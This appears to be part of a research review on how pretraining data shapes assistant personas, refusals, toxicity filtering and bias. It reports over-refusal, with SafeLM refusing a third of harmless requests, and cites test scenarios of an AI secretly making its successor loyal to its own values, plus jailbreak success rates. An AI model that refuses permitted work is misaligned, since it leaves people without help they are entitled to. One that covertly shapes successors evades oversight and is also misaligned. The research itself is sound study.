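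Most of these experiments made a model behave worse. Whether good behaviour spreads in the same way matters more for safety training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. The training may have selected a better character, but ordinary generalisation from good examples would also explain the result.

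*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence for this view, from a model's internal activations. The researchers had successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 write about an evil character and a harmless one. They averaged the activations over each set of texts and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes its text more evil. The first usable differences appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the early ones still worked on the fully post-trained assistant. They conclude that post-training draws out personas that pretraining has already formed.

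However, their four traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. The experiment is good evidence that unwanted characters form early and survive post-training, but weaker evidence about where the careful character comes from. Marks and colleagues cite a study that addresses this question more directly. It found a direction in assistants' activations that separates assistant-like behaviour from other personas, with helpful professionals near the assistant end. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent human characters of that type.

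### Where the account may be incomplete

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) states that the strongest form of this account implies one could understand all of an assistant's behaviour by questioning its base model. Marks and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that post-training teaches new skills, such as Anthropic's own syntax for using tools, and that the assistant need not be the same character in every conversation.

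Anthropic is unsure whether post-training also creates goals that belong to no persona. In the operating system view, the network only simulates characters, perhaps with a few light additions such as a content filter. In the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and merely plays the assistant. An intermediate possibility is a simple routing mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. Anthropic also doubts whether the account will hold for models with much longer post-training.

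The content filter matters more than the monster to the dispute about human text, because a filter changes what the model writes without selecting any speaker. Marks and colleagues have evidence of something like a filter. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a document with a heading that presented it as instructions for making anthrax. It contained a first step and the number 2, and nothing marked it as a conversation with an assistant. The model changed the subject every time. Someone who has just written the first step of a recipe almost never does that, so this is about as close to invention as any behaviour they describe.

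In another test, the model had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave each side about half over many versions of the test, so the trained model was worse at predicting the coin toss. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes.

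Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found internal features present only after post-training. In one study these were under 1% of all features, but such features often concern refusal, the behaviour for which a human source matters most to the selection view. They add that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret with current tools. If so, the evidence makes their account look better supported than it is.

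### Base models that refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models often refuse harmful requests, although researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the first Llama (7 billion). They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

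Kissane and colleagues then looked for the mechanism by computing a "refusal direction", the average difference between a network's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the base models' activations raised refusals to over 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated refusals, and directions from the chat versions worked in the base versions. In these two families, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

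One objection is that the base models may have learned to refuse from other assistants. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and its refusals had begun to spread across the web. Commenters on the post added that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety, and that the data for Qwen 2, the next Qwen generation, included text written by earlier Qwen models. A refusal learned this way would still come from the pretraining data, but from text written by a model that had already had safety training.

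The first Llama is a better test, because its web text predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the base model's refusal direction, the model often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. Removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing. They conclude that, for this model, post-training probably did more than strengthen an existing mechanism.

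A participant in the discussion under the post reported also testing Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. The model refused 13% of the harmful requests. This answers the strong form of the objection, since it shows that a model can refuse without having read a chatbot transcript. It also suggests that much of the 48% may come from newer data. Pythia often wrote nonsense, so some of the 13% may be nonsense that happened to begin like a refusal.

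Pythia refused every harmful request when given an introduction describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, though in many refusals it also claimed that it was unable to help. The selection view predicts that a few words about the speaker can have this effect. One commenter guessed that a base model would write a "henchman" with far fewer scruples than an "assistant". But the participant gave no refusal rate for harmless requests with the same introduction, so Pythia may have been refusing everything rather than selecting a careful speaker.

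### Pretraining with different text about AI

If assistants draw on characters in the corpus, changing those characters should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using text about AI systems. They use "alignment prior" to mean the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a particular persona. They expected an AI persona's prior to depend on how the training text describes AI.

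One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. One model had ordinary data. Another had data with no documents that matched a long list of AI-related terms. The other two had ordinary data plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

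The test consisted of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow the official specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts cover the same scenarios as the machine-written documents. The other 1,503 come from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents for them. All four models then received the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations with direct preference optimisation. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, where guessing would score 50%.

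| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | Post-trained, articles | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and mostly survived post-training. The evidence that ordinary text makes models misaligned is less clear, because scores of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tice and colleagues got a clearer result when they added the documents in a final billion tokens of training. Misaligned choices on the article questions then rose to 74% with documents about badly behaved AI and fell to about 1% with documents about well-behaved AI.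 So text about AI can make a model more or less misaligned, at least on these questions.

After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. If post-training simply selected among characters learned in pretraining, the extra bad characters should have led to more misaligned choices. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the same kind of document only towards the end of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices about 45% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

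Post-training also made the best model slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. The safety examples in post-training mainly concerned misuse and toxicity, while the questions are about deception and the pursuit of power, so the table can't show whether pretraining works better than safety training aimed at the same behaviour. The finished OLMo 3 assistant of similar size scored 15% on the article questions without being trained on any of these documents, although its other training was more extensive.

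Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the post-trained models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training, whereas the elasticity that Ji and colleagues proposed would have moved them back towards their base rates. A full return to its base rate would have changed the ordinary model's score by only ten points, so this was not a severe test, but it is evidence against the idea that any further training revives pretraining behaviour. After fine-tuning on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, however, all four models became broadly misaligned, and the documents about well-behaved AI gave no consistent protection.

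Capabilities fell modestly. The average score over seven benchmarks was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% for the model given documents about well-behaved AI throughout training, and 47% when those documents were added late. The largest falls were from 66% to 55% on physical common sense and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. Scores also fell for the model given documents about badly behaved AI, to 46% on average and 54% on physical common sense, so the loss seems to come from adding this sort of synthetic text, however the AI in it behaves. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per recipe, so some of the loss may be chance.

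It is less clear that the documents selected a good character rather than taught the right response to a certain type of question. Stories about kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than documents built around the test scenarios. Scores on the five standard personality traits hardly differed between the models.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents by Tice and colleagues. They then gave the models reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the two sets led to similar scores, and on one the bad documents led to a better score. On tasks where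 the model acts as an agent, neither set made a significant difference on average. A model that had taken on a good character should have behaved better in most of these settings. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply make the topic of alignment more prominent.

### Common, rare and missing speakers

Even if its results are taken at face value, the alignment pretraining experiment tests only a small part of the selection view. The list of AI terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, but less than that was about AI, because Tice and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The experiment shows how text about AI affects the choices of a model that acts as an AI in dramatic situations. It provides little evidence about human-written insults and slurs, which appear throughout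 the corpus.

The descriptions of well-behaved AI systems in the experiment weren't human text either, since other language models wrote them. Marks and colleagues also want an assistant to have traits that they note are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off and able to coordinate with many copies of itself. They suggest writing new characters with these traits and adding them to the training data. This is sensible, but it implies that the corpus has hardly any characters to select for some behaviours. Civility is different, because the web has plenty of examples of patient people.

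Selecting a rare speaker also changes the overall frequencies, by up to 6.9 nats for a persona that writes one reply in a thousand. In a thread where hardly anyone stays civil, writing like the few who do changes the frequencies at least as much as filtering out the abuse. The selection view doesn't refute this, but it gives a reason to accept the change, since someone asking about tyres doesn't want the average reply.

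It matters which account is right, though, for a researcher who simulates forum quarrels. If safety training has only changed how often the model imitates each kind of speaker, the model can still imitate quarrelsome forum members, and a suitable prompt might bring them back in realistic proportions. If it has added filters like the one that seems to act on the anthrax recipe, asking for a different speaker may not be enough.

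## How much human text is harmful, and whose text gets the label

It is hard to measure how much harmful text training corpora contain. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used GPT-4o to label three million English web pages. A million came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training corpora draw on. The others came from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered versions of Common Crawl.

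Pages labelled toxic do harm, for example by promoting racial hatred, advertising a drug market or romanticising suicide. Pages labelled topical only discuss harm, for example by reporting on a riot, explaining ethical hacking or listing treatments for addiction. All other pages are labelled safe.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
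| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.11% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

About half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual. FineWeb has far fewer sexual ones but nearly as many toxic pages overall, mainly because of the self-inflicted harm category, which is largely extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The filtered corpora also contain more topical pages, since their filters favour news, health and law over shopping sites. C4 has about three topical pages for every toxic one, so a filter that can't tell them apart would mostly remove legitimate discussion.

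### Definitions, thresholds and units

Meta scored a 10% sample of the English documents in Llama 2's training corpus with HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, and about 0.2% scored 0.5 or higher. That is a twentieth of the toxic share in Common Crawl, although Meta had deliberately not filtered its data for toxicity. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the corpora, but measurements of the same corpus also vary. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, put the toxic share of C4 at 0.6%, compared with Mendu and colleagues' 2.11%.

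Part of the difference is in the definitions. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective, the commercial classifier behind *RealToxicityPrompts*, which is meant to detect comments rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The jibe on the cycling forum fits that description, but it probably doesn't fit Mendu and colleagues' category of hate and violence, which covers racial hatred, terrorism and harassment campaigns. But they count even polite health misinformation as toxic. One sentence labelled toxic was a mild claim that microwave manufacturers don't care to examine the oven's effects on food and health.

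Meta's version of HateBERT was narrower, because its training examples were statements about social groups. The audits found similar rates of roughly that kind of content, 0.2% in Llama 2's corpus and 0.2% to 0.3% in the other three, though this may be partly luck. *Going over FineWeb with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier study that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times Mendu and colleagues' figure. The same study found sexually explicit content on about 2% of pages, almost exactly as Mendu and colleagues did, so researchers seem to agree more on what counts as pornography than on what counts as hate speech.

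The choice of threshold matters even more. The 0.6% figure for C4 uses a Perspective score of 0.5 as the cut-off. For their training experiments, Welbl and colleagues also tried stricter cut-offs, which removed 15% of C4 at 0.2, 43% at 0.1 and 78% at 0.05. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual open model whose developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language, a rule that removes the same share however harmless the documents are.

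The unit of text also affects the count. Suppose a forum page has 20 posts, three of which score 0.95 and the rest 0.02. Meta scored each line and took the average, which for this page would be 0.16, well under the cut-off. When Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective on their own test pages, they cut each page into chunks of 500 characters and took the highest score, which would label the same page toxic.

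These choices determine how large the conflict with safety appears. Removing a share $p$ of pages as toxic shifts the text distribution by $-\ln(1-p)$ nats. That is about 0.04 nats on Mendu and colleagues' figure for Common Crawl, 0.002 on Meta's figure, and as much as 1.5 with Welbl and colleagues' strictest cut-off. That cut-off labels 78% of C4 as toxic, and nobody thinks that much of it is abusive, so most of the 1.5 nats comes from excessive caution.

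### Why the test scores cannot correct the count

GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. The experts agreed with 87% of its toxic labels (precision 0.87), and it found 79% of the pages they considered toxic (recall 0.79). Precision was only 0.59 for self-inflicted harm, which makes FineWeb's 1.6% in that category doubtful. In the hate category, GPT-4o had trouble with pages that only reported someone's hateful remark.

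Written instructions do not make the labels consistent either. Given the same prompt, Google's Gemma 2 found 23% of the toxic pages, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, but the gap still shows that a count of toxic pages depends heavily on the labelling model.

The precision and recall can't reliably be used to correct the 4.1%, because the 491 test pages are not a random sample. GPT-4o first reduced a million pages to about 50,000 that might relate to harm. The researchers then chose pages from these to cover every category and added some unrelated ones. About a third of the test pages were toxic (167, if no page belongs to two categories).

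Let $s$ be the true toxic share of Common Crawl and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic pages that GPT-4o wrongly labels toxic. The labelled share is then

$$0.041 = 0.79\,s + f\,(1-s).$$

In the test set, the reported scores imply about 20 false positives among 324 non-toxic pages, so $f$ is about 6%. Putting that into the equation gives a toxic share of about −3%. The answer is impossible because a classifier that wrongly flagged 6% of harmless pages would flag more than 4.1% of the web even if none of it were toxic. The false-positive rate must be much lower on recipes and product listings than on the difficult pages in the test set. Mendu and colleagues don't report it, and the true share depends heavily on it:

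| False-positive rate on the web | True toxic share | Precision on the web |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 77% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 53% |
| 4% | 0.1% | 3% |

The table assumes that recall on the web is also 0.79. That figure may be too high, because toxic pages that GPT-4o missed in the first selection had little chance of reaching the test set.

Classifiers can have very low precision on ordinary training data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier gave 4.7% of the documents in a large sample of Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, a score of 3 or more, the threshold for harmful. On re-annotation, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 fell below the threshold. Of those that had scored 4, 98% got a lower score, though some may still have counted as harmful. The 4.1% figure came from a different classifier, so this result doesn't show that it is inflated to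 the same degree, but it does show that when a classifier flags a few per cent of pages, most of them can be false alarms.

### Bias without toxicity

A corpus can be biased even if every page in it is polite. Meta counted certain pronouns in Llama 2's corpus. Of the documents that contained any of these pronouns, 51% contained *he* or one of its forms and 28% contained *she* or one of its forms. Even if a toxicity filter removed 4% of these documents, all containing *he* and none containing *she*, the shares would still be 49% and 30%.

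Other counts show a Western skew. "American" appeared in 69% of the documents that mentioned a nationality, and "Christian" in 33% of those that mentioned a religion. But word counts are easy to misread. More documents contained "female" than "male", possibly because writers tend to state a person's sex when they consider it unusual.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted named people instead. In their samples from Common Crawl, 79% of the mentions were of men, and two-thirds were of Western men. They then tried five filters for harmful content. The one that removed the most, a list of mainly sexual words, removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. This raised men's share of the remaining mentions only slightly, from 78.5% to 78.8%. The study may overstate the original skew toward men and Westerners, since it identified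 people through Wikipedia and related databases, which cover more men and more Westerners.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that filters for text quality don't substitute for filters for harm. A classifier trained to prefer pages like those Reddit users share kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones, which raised the proportion of harmful sentences in the remaining text.

Bias can also lie in what people write around a group's name. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that 73% of the positive or negative words in C4 paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent from Al Jazeera's. A gap like this can arise from ordinary news about wars and crimes. A question-answering model pretrained on C4 also favoured Jewish people over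 Arab people when it had to guess, for example, which of two women was a bad driver, but the paper did not show that the text caused this preference.

### The word list behind C4

C4's makers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled for a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge and colleagues' totals imply that this filter removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, as one would expect if long pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the discarded pages, only 31% belonged to clusters of largely sexual content. Other clusters concerned medicine, science and law.

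Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in what the model calls White-aligned English. Among pages with identity terms, the list was most likely to remove those that mentioned a sexual orientation. Many of those removals fit the list's aim, but in a manual check of 50 discarded pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

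After filtering, 0.07% of the pages were in African-American English. Restoring the removed pages would raise this to only about 0.11%. As with named women, the filter widened a large gap that already existed.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's word list and six newer systems on sentences from about 103,000 English documents in Common Crawl. Like the word list, three of the newer systems are filters for pretraining data: a list of slurs called Hatebase, a toxicity classifier from the original Dolma corpus, and HateBERT. The other three, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, are guardrails, models that check requests and answers while an assistant is in use.

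The systems often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and those two. Of the filters, the old word list agreed most with the guardrails, with a kappa of 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard.

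The guardrails also flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had caught, for quite different reasons. Over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's flags concerned toxicity and the representation of groups, and nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics.

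Stranisci and colleagues then compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups:

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
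| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for all mentions of each group. The word list, for example, removes three-quarters of the flagged sentences about transgender people, not three-quarters of all such sentences. The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures show this clearly for only one of the four filters. The evidence is stronger for the guardrails, because guardrails from three developers with different definitions of harm show the same pattern for women and transgender people.

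Flagging rates were highest for Central America. Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences that mentioned the region or its people, compared with 26% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europe. C4's word list and Qwen3Guard each flagged about 99% of the Central American sentences. The comparison doesn't control for content, however. If many of these sentences came from pornographic pages that advertise women by nationality, a fair system would flag them too. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions harm filters removed. Some of the gap between women and men may therefore reflect how often people write about women sexually, which is a bias in the text as well as in the filter.

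Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences. The researchers asked them whether they would remove the document and what harm might come from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which the students would have kept. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages are not error rates for the web as a whole.

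The students didn't always agree either (kappa = 0.46), and similar texts could lead to opposite decisions. An advert for webcam performers was a candidate for removal because it objectified sex workers, while an advert for call girls was worth keeping because removing it would make sex workers less visible. Both reasons are sensible, and making a classifier more accurate wouldn't settle which one it should follow.

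### Models trained to avoid toxic text

Errors in labels can carry over into models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse prediction. One method, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities, equivalent to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats per token.

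Those two sets of tweets came from different sources, so they may differ in more than subject. The comparison of dialects is better controlled because it used versions of the same tweets in African-American and White-aligned English. Detoxification again worsened the model's predictions more for African-American English. Perplexity was already about three times as high in that dialect before detoxification, and it was nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting of one method. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models went off topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

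Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. The data also contains a lot of real abuse aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with toxicity even when the sentence is harmless.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained from scratch on filtered versions of C4. With no extra filtering, loss was almost identical on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). Filtering raised loss more for actresses than for actors, and more for African-American English than for White-aligned English. When the most strictly filtered model continued web prompts, 30% of the outputs that Perspective still rated as toxic contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified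 models harmless, so lowering the scores further might have removed more mentions of gay people without making the model any less abusive.

This kind of damage can also have little effect on the loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished texts accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, it raises the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ per token. If a filter rejected 99% of all texts about actresses, the model would hardly ever mention them, but its loss on a 100-token passage about an actress would rise by less than 0.05 nats per token.

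Both studies show how a biased label can harm a model. They predate modern assistants and did not test preference training, so today's assistants may handle these dialects better or worse.

### How far web text represents people

A web corpus is a poor sample of humanity even before filtering. Dodge and colleagues found that servers in the United States hosted 51% of a sample of C4's pages. For every thousand pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 34, the Philippines one, and Pakistan and Nigeria fewer than one each, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to where the writer lives, but this imprecision could hardly explain differences this large.

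The dialect model assigned 97.8% of C4's pages to White-aligned English. This is limited evidence of who wrote the pages, because people of every background use standard English when they write for a website. But a model trained on C4 gets very little text that reflects the way many of those people talk.

Some of the text isn't human writing. C4's largest source is Google's patent site, and up to about a tenth of the patents C4 took from it may be machine translations. Popularity also affects which pages are included. GPT-2's corpus consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and *RealToxicityPrompts* notes that those users are disproportionately male. Perspective classified 4.3% of that corpus as toxic, compared with 2.1% of an open imitation, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums.

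Training corpora therefore do contain harmful text, but by most standards it makes up only a small share of pages. That share is a few per cent if the label covers pornography, dieting advice and misinformation, and probably well under one per cent for hatred alone. It is weak evidence of how people behave, because the corpus heavily over-represents some of them. Departing from the training text can thus make a model more representative of people. For example, a model that wrote *she* as often as *he* would reflect the population better than Llama 2's corpus does.

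## Whether changing the pretraining data removes the conflict

If a base model writes insults because its corpus contains them, a developer could change the corpus. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Safety Pretraining*. They say post-training only redirects or suppresses what a model has learned from harmful text, without removing it, so the behaviour returns under attack or after a little more fine-tuning. They compare good training to raising children, who first encounter violence and injustice in settings where somebody explains them. A model trained this way should need much less correction afterwards.

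Developers have tried removing harmful text, labelling it, rewriting it, and keeping it with added commentary. These methods differ in how much human text the model still learns, which determines whether they end the departure from human text or only move it to another stage.

### The cycling thread in a changed corpus

A developer who removes harmful text from the pretraining data would delete the insults from the cycling thread. Ideally, the model then learns the filtered proportions directly, 62.5% tyre recommendations and 37.5% warnings from a moderator, and there are no insults left for safety training to remove. The model is still 0.92 nats from what people write in such threads, as far as before, but the difference now comes from the developer's selection of data.

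In practice, filters usually delete whole pages, so a filter that drops every thread containing an insult also drops the patient replies to insults. The corpus then has no examples of people staying civil in a quarrel, and pretraining puts hardly any constraint on what the model does when a user pastes one in.

Labelling avoids this. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of using preference scores during pretraining, on models with roughly 100 million parameters. The best was conditional training, in which the developer puts one marker before text that scores well and another before text that scores badly, then supplies the good marker whenever the model is in use. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback.

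If a share $p$ of the replies to a prompt are bad, the original distribution is a mixture of the two labelled ones:

$$\pi_0(y|x) = (1-p)\,\pi(y|x,\text{good}) + p\,\pi(y|x,\text{bad}).$$

An ideal model trained this way can still reproduce the human frequencies, including the 60% rate of insults, if the two markers are mixed in their natural proportions. Supplying only the good marker produces the same 0.92-nat departure from those frequencies as filtering, but this happens while the model is in use, so a researcher who simulates forum quarrels can reverse it by changing the marker.

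Rewriting the pretraining data usually moves the model further from human text than filtering does. For example, a language model might rewrite the cycling thread as a short lesson on courtesy, but people seldom respond to a jibe about tyres that way.

With commentary, the developer leaves the thread unchanged and adds a note in which an assistant says that the second poster was rude. Only the notes depart from human text, so the model still learns the thread as people wrote it and learns separately how an assistant would judge it.

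### SafeLM

Maini and colleagues combined removal, rewriting and labelling in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. This also increases false alarms, which are already common in such filters. One language model they tested for scoring texts gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for "potential radiation exposure".

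A small Llama model then rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for help with something harmful, such as fraud or malware, and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.

Maini and colleagues say that rewriting preserves the essential facts, but one of their examples makes this doubtful. The original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The excerpt they print omits the town, the year and the souvenirs, and adds the trees, which the original never mentions.

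To label unsafe text, they inserted a special tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. While the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam checks how likely the tag is to come next after each candidate continuation. It discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most likely and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

They added the changes one at a time to find out which step mattered. Every model in this comparison was also instruction-tuned with safety examples and then fine-tuned on school maths problems. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after all this training and, where reported, the average score on nine tests of general ability.

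| Pretraining data | Successful attacks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | about 8.4% | – |

Removing unsafe text alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such text can't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, moral education added 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the tags (nearly 12), although they describe its gain as the largest. Each figure also depends on the order of the steps, since moral education might have had a larger effect, or none, if the refusal dialogues had not come before it.

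The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% measures how well safety survives unrelated training, rather than how safe the models were when they first became assistants. Maini and colleagues describe all the attack rates as near zero before the training on maths problems, but they also say that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10% beforehand. Before any instruction tuning, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the ordinary base model and 11% of the time on the safety-pretrained one.

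The tags provide the most direct evidence that timing matters. After the maths problems, about 8% of attacks succeeded against the model pretrained with tags, compared with about 30% when tags appeared only in instruction tuning. However, the model pretrained with tags had also seen far more tagged text, which may explain part of its advantage.

The refusal dialogues are much like the demonstrations that annotators write for supervised fine-tuning, except that a language model wrote them and the developer used them earlier in training. To that extent, SafeLM moves safety training earlier instead of making it unnecessary. Maini and colleagues say in their introduction that SafeLM is modestly less helpful because it over-refuses, which is a common side effect of safety training, but they found no such loss in their own test of 300 harmless requests.

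*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* separately found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests on two standard tests. When the researchers applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, though more attacks succeeded. Both versions had the same pretraining, so much of the over-refusal must have come from the original post-training.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

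Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did the opposite and added toxic text to the corpus. Their reason has to do with how networks store concepts. Many concepts, like refusal, seem to have a direction in a network's activations, but a network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other,

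$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

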